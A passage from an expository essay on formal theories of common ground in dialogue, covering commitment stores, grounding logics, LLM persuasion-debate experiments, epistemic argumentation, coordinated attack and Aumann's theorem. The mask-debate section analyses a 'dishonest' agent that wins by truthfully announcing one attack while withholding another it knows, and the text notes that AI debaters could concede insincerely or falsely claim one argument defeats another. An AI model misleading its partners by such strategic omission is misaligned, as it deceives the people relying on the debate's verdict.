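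Walton and Macagno think knowledge is too strict a standard for premises like the one about Athens, which hold only until someone finds an exception. People also accept many premises they cannot verify, such as the findings of experts, because nobody disputes them or has reason to. Walton and Macagno call this provisional acceptance.

They reject belief as the basis of common ground for a different reason, which is that beliefs are private and hard to establish without psychological testing. This is a good reason to keep beliefs out of the rules of a dialogue, but it does not show that shared belief is unimportant, or that people who seek common ground want only a shared record.

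Commitments can also be unspoken. Walton and Macagno attribute the Athens premise to both sides although neither has stated it. To settle what the parties have silently accepted, they allow a participant to dispute such a premise in a separate dialogue about the dialogue. In their example, White cites an expert and Black demands proof that the expert is unbiased. White replies that people may presume experts to be unbiased, Black concedes, and the presumption stands.

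### Five moves and what they do to the stores

The modern study of these systems began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970. He gave each participant a commitment store and laid down rules for adding and removing statements. Later systems vary, but Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, finds that most share the same basic moves:

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store |
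|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | adds p |
| why p | asks for a reason for p | none |
| p since q | gives q as a reason for p | adds q and, in some systems, p or the link from q to p |
| concede p | admits p | adds p |
| retract p | withdraws p | removes p |

The systems differ more over how a move affects the listener. In Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system, a speaker's claim also commits the listener until the listener challenges it, on the principle that silence implies consent. One participant could therefore create a lot of common ground by making many claims that the other doesn't challenge.

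Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 system is more demanding. It separates assertions, which a participant must defend if challenged, from concessions, which need no defense. If a participant's commitments logically imply something the other side has asserted, the participant must concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it. Anyone who gives an incomplete argument also becomes committed to its missing premise, and the listener must concede or challenge that premise too.

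In the mask debate, the proponent defends the policy that everybody should wear a surgical mask, and the opponent doubts it. Both sides' commitment stores start empty, and a "since" move adds both the reason and the conclusion to the speaker's store.

| Move | Proponent's store | Opponent's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proponent: claim "everybody should wear a mask" | policy | empty |
| 2. Opponent: why? | policy | empty |
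| 3. Proponent: since masks protect others | policy, masks protect others | empty |
| 4. Opponent: concede "masks protect others" | policy, masks protect others | masks protect others |
| 5. Opponent: the policy is wrong, since masks are in short supply | policy, masks protect others | masks protect others, shortage, policy is wrong |
| 6. Proponent: retract the policy | masks protect others | masks protect others, shortage, policy is wrong |

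At the end, the only statement in both stores is that masks protect others. The proponent has withdrawn the policy but has not accepted that it is wrong, so the two sides agree on a reason for the policy but not on the policy itself. The same policy was accepted under the grounded rule because people can use home-made masks. That point is missing from the stores here because they contain only what somebody has said, and the proponent never said it.

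With more than two participants, a designer has to decide how many of their commitment stores must contain a statement before it counts as common ground. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a collective "agreement store" that summarises what the agents have agreed on. A statement enters this store once two agents have committed to it, so in a group of five, the store could list a statement that three members have never endorsed.

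### Whose turn it is, when the dialogue ends and who wins

The simplest way to decide a winner is to look at the commitment stores. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent wins once everyone is committed to the claim, and the opponent wins once nobody is. The opponent therefore wins the mask dialogue at move 6. In conflict resolution, by contrast, something other than the stores can settle the outcome, as when a court convicts a defendant who maintains his innocence to the end.

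In Prakken's own system, from 2005, one player is also winning at every point. As he explains in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Asking why, answering with a reason and giving a counterargument are attacks, while conceding and retracting are surrenders. A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. It is "out" if some attack on it is in. A refinement lets a player concede one premise of an argument and still challenge the others. The proponent is winning whenever the opening claim is in.

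After move 3 of the mask dialogue, the proponent is winning, because they have answered the opponent's question with a reason. The counterargument at move 5 puts that reason out, so the question is in again and the opening claim is out. If the proponent had replied at move 6 that home-made masks are good enough, the counterargument would have been out and the proponent would have been winning again.

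One version of the system uses this status to control turns. Players may make only relevant moves, and a move is relevant only if changing its target's status to "out" would make the speaker the current winner. Each turn then consists of any number of surrenders followed by one attack, as in moves 4 and 5. The dialogue ends when the player to move has no legal move.

These rules keep a discussion on the subject, but Prakken acknowledges that players can still lie, or avoid losing by attacking forever. For example, an opponent can ask why p, then why q when the proponent offers q as a reason, and so on. One remedy he mentions is a third party who can shift the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise.

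Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud tied the moves to the players' beliefs. In their system, a player may assert only what it can support with an argument, and must concede a claim if its standards for acceptance allow. It reasons from its own beliefs and the other player's commitments. Prakken shows that two players can then agree on a claim that their combined beliefs do not support. In his example, White believes q and that q implies p, while Black believes that q is false. When White claims p, Black must concede at once, because White's claim gives Black a trivial argument for p and Black has no argument against it. Enforcing such rules on language models would also require knowing what they believe, if they believe anything.

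### A statement can be grounded although its speaker disbelieves it

Prakken illustrates the gap between commitment and belief with a defendant who protests his innocence while knowing he is guilty. *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006) provides a logic for such cases. It writes G_I A for "A is publicly grounded for group I", which means that all the members have publicly expressed A and accepted it as true. This is a stronger condition than Clark's grounding, which requires only understanding, and it is unrelated to the grounded extension. For a group of one, grounding is the same as belief, so G_i A means that agent i believes A.

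When a member i asserts A in front of the group I, it is immediately grounded that i believes A, written G_I G_i A. The others may privately think that i is lying, but they cannot deny that i has made the commitment. A itself is not yet grounded. If A is about the outside world rather than the members' own attitudes, it becomes grounded exactly when G_I G_i A holds for every member i. G_I A does not imply that any particular member i really believes A (G_i A).

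In the main example, agent 0 believes that agent 2 is smart but privately tells agent 1 that agent 2 is not. Agent 1 agrees. Agent 2 then joins the conversation, agent 0 declares that agent 2 is smart, and the other two accept this. "Agent 2 is not smart" is now grounded for agents 0 and 1, and "agent 2 is smart" is grounded for all three. The logic rules out contradictions among one group's grounded statements but not between those of different groups.

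Common belief could not describe this case, because if the pair had a common belief that agent 2 is not smart, agent 0 would believe it too. Grounding also differs from social commitment, which concerns what agents must do. Say one diner asks another whether she can pass the salt. In theories of social commitment, the question typically creates a conditional commitment for the second diner to pass it, which becomes unconditional if she says yes. For Gaudou and colleagues, the question establishes only that the first diner wants the salt, or wants to know whether the second can pass it.

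Their logic also makes a concession weaker than an assertion. Asserting A records that the speaker believes A, whereas conceding A records only that the speaker does not believe the opposite. So move 4 of the mask dialogue does not ground the statement that masks protect others, even though the statement ends up in both stores. Overlapping stores are a fairly weak test of agreement, since one side may only have declined to object.

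### Dropped commitments and dishonest ones

People often contradict what they said earlier, and the reason matters. Asher and Lascarides's *Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue* compares two conversations. In one, A says that it is raining, B says that it isn't, and A replies, "Oh, you're right". In the other, while C is out of earshot, A tells B that C is stupid, and B agrees. Then, when C is listening, A says that C is smart.

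In the first conversation, A accepts B's correction, so A's new commitment replaces the old one and both speakers are now committed to the claim that it is not raining. In the second, A's last remark does not respond to anything earlier and withdraws nothing. Asher and Lascarides assume that a commitment made to a group is also made to every smaller group within it. A's commitments to B therefore include both that C is stupid and that C is smart. B can tell that A has been dishonest but not what A really thinks. C heard only the last remark and will normally conclude that A meant it.

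Gaudou and colleagues would record the two remarks under different groups, where they do not contradict each other. This correctly describes what each group has settled, but Asher and Lascarides's version is more useful for catching a liar.

It also connects commitments to beliefs. By default, the listener infers that speakers believe what they have committed themselves to, and drops this inference when the commitments conflict. If everyone reasons this way and knows that the others do, then normally everyone believes the shared commitments, believes that the others believe them, and so on. The inference assumes that speakers are usually sincere, so it should not apply to a debater, human or machine, who has been assigned a side.

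### When does "OK" settle what someone said?

A record of commitments is of little use if people can deny what is on it. In *OK or not OK?*, Venant and Asher (2015) discuss a legal examination in which a questioner asks a witness whether he had an account at a certain bank. The witness says no. The questioner says "OK" and then asks whether he is saying that he had no account at Credit Suisse. The questioner need not believe the witness, but wants to make sure he cannot later deny saying it.

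A witness with only a simple commitment to having had no account can still say, without contradicting himself, that he never made that commitment. If he is also committed to having made it, he can deny that further commitment, and so on. A common commitment, the counterpart of common knowledge, rules out every such denial. Both parties are committed to the witness's having said he had no account, both are committed to both being so committed, and so on without end.

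The difficulty is how an acknowledgement such as "OK" could produce this. Venant and Asher consider two ways of interpreting the witness's answer:

- On the strong interpretation, the answer immediately creates a common commitment that he said it. "OK" is then superfluous, unless it means that the questioner agrees with him.
- On the weak interpretation, the answer commits only the witness. "OK" commits the questioner to the witness's having committed himself, a further "OK" from the witness adds one more level, and no finite number of them is enough. Ann and Bob's emails about dinner had the same problem.

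Making the acknowledgement stronger does not help. If "OK" could create a common commitment on its own, one person could say he doesn't want to go to a meeting, and another could commit him to going by replying, "OK, thank you very much for agreeing to go".

Venant and Asher first prove that the strong interpretation has the same effect as the weak one followed by every possible acknowledgement, every acknowledgement of those acknowledgements, and so on forever. Each round changes only one level of commitments, so the logic can represent the infinite series as a single step.

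They then propose that "OK" is ambiguous. It may acknowledge only that the witness has answered, or it may acknowledge that his answer is already a common commitment. In their words, "one has to ask" which is meant, and the questioner does so with the follow-up about Credit Suisse. If the witness says yes, he commits himself to the claim that it is a common commitment that he denied having the account. He can then no longer deny it at any level without contradicting himself, and one more simple acknowledgement from the questioner makes the commitment common.

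A speaker cannot consistently deny having said something, but can still take it back. In the example, the witness actually answers that he is sorry and did have an account there. Such a self-correction erases the earlier commitment and whatever depended on it, including common commitments.

Two language models that read the same complete transcript nearly meet the conditions for the strong interpretation, because no message gets lost. They can still disagree about what a message meant. In another of Venant and Asher's examples, a speaker says that N. isn't coming to the meeting and that the meeting has been cancelled. The listener thinks N. isn't coming because the meeting was cancelled, but the speaker meant that it was cancelled because N. isn't coming. A complete transcript would not have prevented this misunderstanding, though a confirming question might have.

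### Language models in a persuasion dialogue

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tested language models in a version of the system in Prakken's 2006 review. Their platform, PERSUASIO, lets debaters write freely, up to five sentences a turn. A language model then labels each sentence as one of six moves, the five above plus a neutral question, and updates the commitment stores. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. Debates were draws if they reached 40 turns without a result or, when people took part, 30 minutes.

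The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI systems. The systems used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the plain model, a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and the same team with a database of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between AI systems, 36 between a person and an AI system, and 12 between people. Robinson and colleagues assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position.

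They ranked the debaters by their results, which they call logical persuasiveness, and by how persuasive 3,234 crowdworkers found them in short excerpts. The crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons in all. The rankings differed considerably:

| Debater | Rank by crowdworkers' judgements | Rank by debate results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, agents and database | 2 | 14 |
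| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Best student by results | 15 | 1 |
| Student ranked last by crowdworkers | 22 | 10 |

In the crowdworkers' ranking, all nine AI systems placed above every student. In the ranking by results, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its ranking lists five). The two rankings put about 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' fluent arguments are not reliably logically sound.

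The gap between the rankings is clear, but the results do not measure soundness very well. Under these rules, debaters who never concede or retract cannot lose, however bad their arguments are. Each AI system also judged for itself whether it had made a losing move, and the instructions ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may simply concede more readily than others. Mistral Medium's second place is also doubtful, because the plain version never debated a person.

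The models were also weak at labelling moves. On 60 test sentences, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only about 0.6. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with neutral questions, which matters less because neither changes the stores. Without those two categories, the best model still scored about 0.75. The study did not test any differences for statistical significance. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rankings may not hold for newer ones.

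### Is a concession only a move in the game?

The main objection to the commitment view is that a concession may reveal nothing about what a participant thinks or will do next. PERSUASIO illustrates the problem. Its debaters defended assigned positions, and the students had agreed to argue for both sides. If one debater conceded a claim, the stores would show agreement on it even if neither debater believed it before or after. An AI system could likewise concede and then defend its original position in the next conversation.

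Defenders of the view can reply that cooperation depends more on public accountability than on sincerity. Partners cannot inspect each other's beliefs, but they can check what each has said, point out contradictions and hold each other to agreements. *GenCoord* (2026) describes AI agents that divide up tasks in this way. They can discuss the work in ordinary language, but a commitment takes effect only when one agent submits a marked proposal listing each agent's tasks and the other accepts it or submits a matching one. This removes the ambiguity of a casual "OK". If both agents then do their tasks, it matters little whether either believed the division was the best one.

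The reply is convincing for joint plans, where agents can see whether a partner keeps its word, but less so for contested factual claims. A person who asks two systems whether masks work wants to know what the evidence supports, and a concession helps only if the evidence prompted it. Accountability also requires commitments to last. Walton and Krabbe's rules on retraction vary with the type of dialogue, and some forbid it. If a language model starts every conversation with an empty commitment store, its partner can hold it to a concession only until that conversation ends.

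## Common ground as common knowledge of the debate

A commitment store records what debaters have said but not what they know, and what they know about each other affects what they say. A debater may hold back an argument because they expect a strong reply, or not mention an objection because they think the other side has missed it. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, can represent such choices. On this view, each move in a debate changes what the participants know about the arguments and about one another, and their common ground is whatever the debate has made common knowledge.

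### Choosing an argument by what the other side knows

*Building an Epistemic Logic for Argumentation* (Schwarzentruber, Vesic and Rienstra, 2012) presents an early logic of this kind. It starts from one big graph of every argument relevant to a subject, such as whether to build more nuclear power plants. Each agent is aware of only some of the arguments, but all agents agree on which arguments attack which. Each world in a possible-worlds model lists the arguments that each agent has. The logic can express, for example, that agent 1 has an argument but believes that agent 2 thinks agent 1 lacks it.

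The logic assumes that agents are right about which arguments they have themselves, and that an agent who lacks an argument believes that everyone else lacks it too. The second assumption has an odd result, even though it is hard to credit others with an argument one has never thought of. A non-expert who knows of no objection to her idea may well suspect that an expert would have one, but the logic makes her certain that nobody does.

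Schwarzentruber and colleagues fix this in a richer logic with "question mark" arguments, which stand for arguments that an agent can imagine but cannot state. The richer logic takes more computing time, and in the worst case the time needed to check whether a description of a debate is consistent grows exponentially with the description's length.

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, in *Persuasive Argumentation and Epistemic Attitudes*, extend the simpler logic to cover what happens when someone speaks. In their main example, a murder suspect wants a detective to accept that he is innocent, although witnesses saw him near the crime scene with a bloody knife. He could reply that he has an identical twin, a known criminal who lives in the city, or that he works at a nearby butcher's. The detective does not know that the twin was in Venice that night, but she does know that the butcher fired the suspect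 a week ago.

The suspect will therefore succeed if he mentions only the twin and fail if he mentions only the butcher's. He wrongly believes the detective has not heard about the firing, so both replies look equally good to him and the outcome depends on luck. If the detective already knew every relevant argument, nothing he said could change her verdict.

The detective in this model is credulous. She adds whatever she hears to her own graph without looking for attacks on it. More elaborate logics allow for a sceptical hearer, who accepts the new argument but privately looks for an attack on it. A sceptical detective would accept that the suspect has a twin, check where the twin was, and find out about Venice. She would then reject the suspect's innocence, knowing that he believed he had convinced her. These logics represent such cases by treating a remark as an event that the participants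 may perceive differently.

Trust can also be mixed, so that it depends on the speaker, the subject and what the hearer thinks the speaker is trying to achieve. The detective may accept the suspect's remark about his twin without checking it if she thinks he doesn't know that witnesses saw him, but she has a reason to check if she thinks he does know. A suspect who understands this will pretend not to know about the witnesses.

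### Private views and the public view

Herzig and Yuste Ginel model a different kind of ignorance, in which agents all have the same arguments but may not notice some of the attacks between them. In the awareness logic, an agent who lacks an argument that someone else has must falsely believe that nobody has it. That logic can therefore describe the agent's beliefs but not its knowledge, since knowledge is never false. Herzig and Yuste Ginel's model avoids this problem because an agent can miss an attack without believing anything false.

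The model consists of an argument graph and several partial copies of it:

| Part of the model | Attacks it contains | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | all attacks that really hold | none |
| Agent i's view | attacks that i knows | all are in the full graph |
| Agent j's view of i's view | attacks that j knows i knows | all are in both i's view and j's view |
| Public view | attacks that are common knowledge | all are in every agent's view of every agent's view |

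The condition on second-order views follows from the fact that knowledge is true. If j knows that i knows of an attack, then i knows of it, so the attack is real and j knows of it too. Another assumption of the model is that agents know what they know, so an agent's view of its own view is the same as its view.

In each move of the debate, one agent announces that one argument attacks another. Agents can announce only attacks they know, so every announcement is true and sincere. Each announcement adds the attack to the public view and to every individual and second-order view at once, and no move removes an attack.

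The state of the debate depends only on the public view. An argument is publicly accepted, in the sceptical sense, if it belongs to every stable extension of the public view. It is publicly rejected if a publicly accepted argument attacks it.

This definition ignores attacks that nobody has made public. Herzig and Yuste Ginel considered a stricter rule, which would accept an argument only if the participants knew that no accepted argument attacked it. But participants discover attacks one at a time and can never rule out another, so under that rule they could never accept anything. The rule they chose determines which arguments are accepted at every stage, but it counts the absence of a public attack in an argument's favour.

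### A true objection that leads to the wrong verdict

Herzig and Yuste Ginel use the mask graph, c → b → a ← b′ ← c′, to show what can go wrong. As before, agent 1 knows all four attacks, and agent 2 knows only that c (home-made masks will do) attacks b (masks are in short supply). Agent 1 also knows that agent 2 knows about this attack. Before anyone speaks, the public view contains no attacks, so all five arguments are accepted in the public verdict, including both objections to the mask policy.

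Agent 1 accepts a, the policy, on its own graph but wants the public verdict to reject it. Herzig and Yuste Ginel call this goal dishonest. Agent 1 can start with either objection:

| Announcements so far | Public verdict on a | Agent 1's own verdict | Agent 2's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| agent 1: b attacks a | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| agent 1: b attacks a; agent 2: c attacks b | accepted | accepted | accepted |
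| agent 1: b′ attacks a | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| agent 1: b′ attacks a, then c′ attacks b′ | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Announcing that b attacks a would not help agent 1, because agent 2 can reply that c attacks b. Agent 1 can foresee this because it knows what agent 2 knows, so it announces instead that b′ (masks do not protect the wearer) attacks a. Agent 2 has no answer, since the only attack it can add does not involve b′. The policy stays publicly rejected as long as agent 1 does not mention c′ (masks protect others). This plan can work, but agent 1 cannot be sure that it will, because agent 2 might have noticed the attack from c′ without agent 1 knowing it.

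Agent 1 truthfully announced an attack, which is now common knowledge. Yet agent 1 does not share the public verdict, and the full graph does not support it. The announcement also misled agent 2, who accepted the policy at the start and now rejects it. Common knowledge guarantees that everything in the public view is true, but the view can still omit something that would change the verdict.

A rule against lying is therefore not enough to protect a debate. Herzig and Yuste Ginel state that the public verdict matches the verdict on the full graph once every attack is public. Requiring debaters to disclose every attack they know would help, but enforcing this would require finding out what they know. The more practical safeguard is an opponent who knows as much as the speaker. If agent 2 had noticed that c′ attacks b′, the trick would have failed.

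### What an announcement makes common knowledge

Herzig and Yuste Ginel's updates are a special case of public announcement logic, which represents a true announcement by deleting every world in which the statement is false. The father's remark to the muddy children worked this way. A statement about the outside world is then true in every remaining world, so it becomes common knowledge in a single step.

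According to Halpern and Moses, the father's public remark becomes common knowledge only if it is common knowledge that everyone knows whatever he says in public. If Alice thought Bob might not have been listening, she would not know that he knew what the father had said, and the remark would not be common knowledge.

The exception is a statement that stops being true when someone announces it. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 2, "c′ attacks b′, and you do not know it". This is true when agent 1 says it, but the announcement deletes the worlds in which c′ does not attack b′. Agent 2 now knows about the attack, so the second half is false. The whole statement cannot be common knowledge, because nobody can know something false. It is now common knowledge that c′ attacks b′ and that agent 2 did not know this before.

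Debaters often say things that stop being true once others hear them, such as "you have overlooked my second point". Herzig and Yuste Ginel's model avoids this problem because speakers announce only that they know of an attack, and this stays true when others learn of the attack.

### The coordinated attack problem

Announcements produce common knowledge only if everyone is sure to hear them. Halpern and Moses studied what happens when messages can get lost, using a problem that Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack and lose if only one does. They start with no plan to attack and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The task is to find a protocol under which they sometimes attack but neither ever attacks alone.

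No such protocol exists. If one did, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals attack. The sender of the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if the enemy had captured that messenger and every later one. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would attack too, with one message fewer than the supposed minimum. This is a contradiction unless the minimum is zero, and it cannot be zero because the generals do not attack if no message gets through.

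*Common knowledge revisited* restates two theorems of Halpern and Moses that connect this result to common knowledge. The first is that under a correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that if communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that however many messages arrive, the generals cannot reach common knowledge that even one has arrived. Two debaters with such a channel could therefore exchange any number of arguments without adding anything to their public view.

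The generals can do much better if they accept a small risk of disagreeing. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines a version of the problem, due to George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, in which the generals must decide after a fixed number of rounds, R. If either is unwilling at the start, neither may attack. If both are willing and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases, they may disagree with some small probability.

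In Varghese and Lynch's solution, one general secretly picks a random number from 1 to R, the number of rounds, and includes it in his messages. Each general tracks his "information level", which rises as he learns that the other is willing to attack, that the other knows he is willing, and so on. A general attacks if he knows the number, knows that both are willing, and has a level at least as high as the number. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the number equals the higher level. The enemy can choose which messengers to capture but cannot read the number, so the chance of disagreement is at most 1 in R, or 1% with 100 rounds.

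Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol can do better than 1 in R. They also show that each information level corresponds to a finite number of repetitions of "everyone knows that". A few levels of knowledge therefore make coordination likely, and more levels make it likelier, but no finite number makes it certain. (The agreement theorems have their own approximate version of common knowledge.)

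### Why a shared transcript might avoid the problem

Halpern and Moses also describe a case in which common knowledge is easy to get. They rank kinds of group knowledge from weakest to strongest. The weakest is distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact, even if no member does. Next comes knowledge that at least one member has, then knowledge that every member has, and so on up to common knowledge. But if several processors share one memory, and everything they know comes from its contents, these differences disappear, and whatever one processor knows is common knowledge.

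Two language models that read the same complete transcript come close to common knowledge of the debate, since no message between them gets lost. But each model must also be able to rely on the other having received the whole transcript. If the software cuts old messages to save space, or gives one model only a summary, the other cannot tell which arguments its opponent has seen, so the generals' problem arises again.

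Developers can help by telling both models in advance that each will always see everything. This corresponds to community membership, another source of common knowledge that Halpern and Moses mention, following Clark and Catherine Marshall. For example, all licensed drivers know what a red light means and can rely on other drivers to know it too. In a computer system, the counterpart is information every processor has from the start.

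A shared transcript still makes only some things common knowledge. If agent 1 has privately noticed that c′ attacks b′, the transcript does not include this, so the trick with the mask policy works just as well. The transcript also shows only that a debater has claimed something. In Herzig and Yuste Ginel's model, an announced attack must be real, because agents can announce only what they know. A language model can write that one argument defeats another when it does not, and a reader who doubts the claim learns only that the model made it.

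### Four logics of common ground

Some logicians define common ground using belief or acceptance, which can be mistaken, instead of knowledge. Miller, Pfau and colleagues (2017), in *Logics of Common Ground*, present four such definitions, intended for teams of people and machines. They illustrate them with remotely piloted vehicles, including a search for a target:

| Common ground as | Definition | Example |
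|---|---|---|
| common belief | everyone believes the claim, believes that everyone believes it, and so on | the team commonly believes that the target is in a certain area |
| collective acceptance | it is common belief that everyone accepts the claim, whether or not they believe it | some members doubt that the target is there but accept it to get the task done |
| context-dependent common ground | what the participants collectively accept in a particular activity or as members of a particular group | a pilot and a vehicle share operating procedures in general, and the vehicle's current location during one mission |
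| salient common ground | the common ground of the activity plus whatever earlier common ground does not conflict with it | a preference that a pilot has shared with a vehicle gives way to a different one for this mission |

Collective acceptance suits debates in which developers assign the sides, since a debater can accept for the sake of argument that masks are available without believing it. Because each debate is a separate context, the last two definitions can represent without contradiction a concession that holds for only one conversation.

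Common belief underlies all four definitions. Even collective acceptance requires everyone to believe that everyone accepts the claim, to believe that everyone believes this, and so on without end. For simplicity, Miller and colleagues keep the usual assumption that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, although they concede that this is unrealistic for people and robots.

### Is common knowledge needed at all?

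The Oxford doctoral thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* defends a much simpler "minimal theory", under which a claim is common ground if every participant accepts it for the purposes of the conversation. Participants don't need any view about what the others accept. The thesis supports this theory by arguing that common knowledge and common belief do not explain how people coordinate.

One argument is that a sensible general would attack once he thought it likely enough that the other would. If 17 messages had got through, it would be absurd for him to tell the king that he held back because 17 were too few. Suppose he puts the probability that the other will attack at p, gains M from a joint attack and loses L by attacking alone. He should then attack when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L. If a defeat is nine times as bad as a victory is good, p must be above 0.9. What the other general believes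 about his beliefs matters only as evidence of whether the other will attack.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only protocols under which the generals sometimes attack but never attack alone. A general who attacks when p is 0.95 accepts a 5% risk of attacking alone. The thesis also challenges the related argument that generals who attack only when they believe the other will attack must have common belief that they are attacking. It objects that "it takes common belief to make common belief". In a possible-worlds model, anything true in every world is common belief, so a modeller who writes the generals' rule into every world makes it common belief before anyone sends a message. If the generals follow the rule but do not have common belief that they follow it, they can attack together without common belief that they are attacking.

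A second argument concerns a game show. Two contestants can see a small tree on the stage but cannot talk. If the tree is taller than six inches and both press a button, they win $1,000,000. A contestant who presses alone, or when the tree is too short, pays $10,000. The tree is 70 inches tall, so obviously both should press.

Suppose that each contestant can judge the tree's height to within six inches and the other's estimate to within one inch. A contestant who guesses 70 inches knows that the tree is at least 64 inches tall. But the other may have guessed 69, so the first contestant knows only that the other knows the tree is at least 63 inches tall. Each further level lowers the guaranteed height by another inch, and by the 59th level it is only six inches. So it is not common knowledge that the tree is taller than six inches, even though both contestants can see it plainly and will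 press the button without hesitation.

The example is a good reason to doubt that ordinary coordination depends on common knowledge. It has less force for debates with a shared transcript, because it relies on small private errors of perception and both debaters receive the same text. It does apply to judgements about how strong an argument is. Two systems may both find an objection weak, but rate it slightly differently and each be unsure how the other rates it. Both could then find it obvious that the objection fails without this being common knowledge.

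The muddy children puzzle, the standard example in favour of common knowledge, is also weaker than it looks. The father's announcement gives the children infinitely many levels of "everyone knows that", but Halpern and Moses note that if k children are muddy, they need only the first k levels to work out that they are muddy.

The thesis also considers machines that need much more computing power for each extra level of thinking about others' thoughts. Such machines might still hold fairly normal conversations, and it seems wrong to say they have no common ground just because they cannot represent an endless series of beliefs. Similarly, writers communicate with readers they cannot identify, and those readers do not know who the other readers are.

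The minimal theory also has a difficulty, which the thesis acknowledges. For example, guests at a fancy party may all see toothpaste on the hostess's forehead but be too polite to mention it. If accepting a claim just means believing it, the toothpaste is common ground, although everyone behaves as if it were not. One remedy is to require that participants also regard the claim as "on the table".

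The same question arises in the mask debate, where both agents know that c attacks b before anyone speaks. If acceptance is just belief, the attack is already common ground, whereas for Herzig and Yuste Ginel it becomes common ground only when one of the agents states it. Their answer seems better here, because agent 2 does not know that agent 1 has noticed the attack and so cannot take it for granted in what it says next.

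How much shared knowledge a debate needs therefore depends on how its result will be used. A protocol that must rule out any chance of one participant acting alone needs common knowledge. In a debate over a contested factual claim, a participant usually loses little by being the only one to accept the claim, so mutual acceptance and an open record are probably enough. The greater danger there is that someone has left out an argument.

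### Building arguments out of beliefs

In all these models, agents know or believe things about arguments, but their beliefs play no part in what an argument is. Lorini (2025), in *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments*, makes arguments out of beliefs instead. Each agent has a belief base, which is a finite list of statements that it explicitly believes, including statements about what others believe. A set of statements is an argument for a conclusion, for a given agent, if it meets four conditions:

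- the agent explicitly believes every statement in the set;
- the statements together imply the conclusion;
- they do not contradict one another;
- the conclusion no longer follows if any of them is left out.

In Lorini's example, Ann wonders whether her husband Bob will fix her flat bicycle tyre. She believes that Bob believes the tyre is flat, and that if he believes this he will fix it, which gives her an argument that he will. She also believes that Bob believes she does not want to cycle to work, and that if he believes this he will not fix it, which gives her an argument that he won't. Their common ground, which Lorini treats as common knowledge, includes the fact that Bob can fix the tyre only if it is flat.

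Ann's beliefs contradict one another, and in standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so she would have to believe every statement. Lorini avoids this by letting an agent focus on part of its belief base, so that each argument uses only its own premises. In the example, Bob does not believe that Ann has no plans to cycle. Her argument that he won't fix the tyre therefore rests on a mistake about his beliefs, which she could correct by asking him.

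In *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021) explain that linking arguments to beliefs risks circularity. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its premises, but rational people should also base their beliefs on good arguments. If every belief needed an argument and every argument needed further beliefs, the process would never end. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel avoid this by including basic beliefs, which come from sources such as observation and need no argument.

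Lorini's definition has an awkward result for AI debaters. If developers assign a language model to oppose the mask policy and it asserts premises it does not believe, it has no argument against the policy in Lorini's sense, however well it argues, but a listener who comes to believe those premises does. In an argument graph, by contrast, an objection counts in full even if nobody believes it.

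## Agreement theorems for agents who exchange probabilities

The agreement theorems are about agents who assign probabilities to claims, whereas in the logics of knowledge and belief an agent either believes a claim or does not. The agents exchange no arguments and only tell each other how likely they think a claim is. Under certain assumptions, this is enough to bring them to the same probability. Their common ground is then that probability, and it is common knowledge that they both hold it.

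### Aumann's theorem

Two agents start with a common prior, which is the same probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Each then receives private evidence that narrows the possibilities to a cell, a group of states the agent cannot tell apart. An agent's posterior for a claim is the fraction of the cell's prior probability that belongs to states where the claim is true.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the agents have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is. Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence", because it is mathematically trivial given the right framework.

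The proof uses the same chains of indistinguishable states that determined what was common knowledge in the muddy children puzzle. We write M for the set of states that these chains reach from the actual state.

1. M consists of whole cells of agent 1, because if it contains one state of a cell, it contains every state that agent 1 cannot tell from it. For the same reason, M consists of whole cells of agent 2.
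2. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is q₁, then agent 1 has this posterior in each of its cells in M.
3. The claim therefore takes up a share q₁ of the probability in each of those cells, and so a share q₁ of M as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning with agent 2's cells, the claim takes up a share q₂ of M.
5. The claim has only one share of M, so q₁ = q₂.

The last step depends on the common prior. If the agents weighted the states differently, the claim could make up a different share of M under agent 1's weights than under agent 2's.

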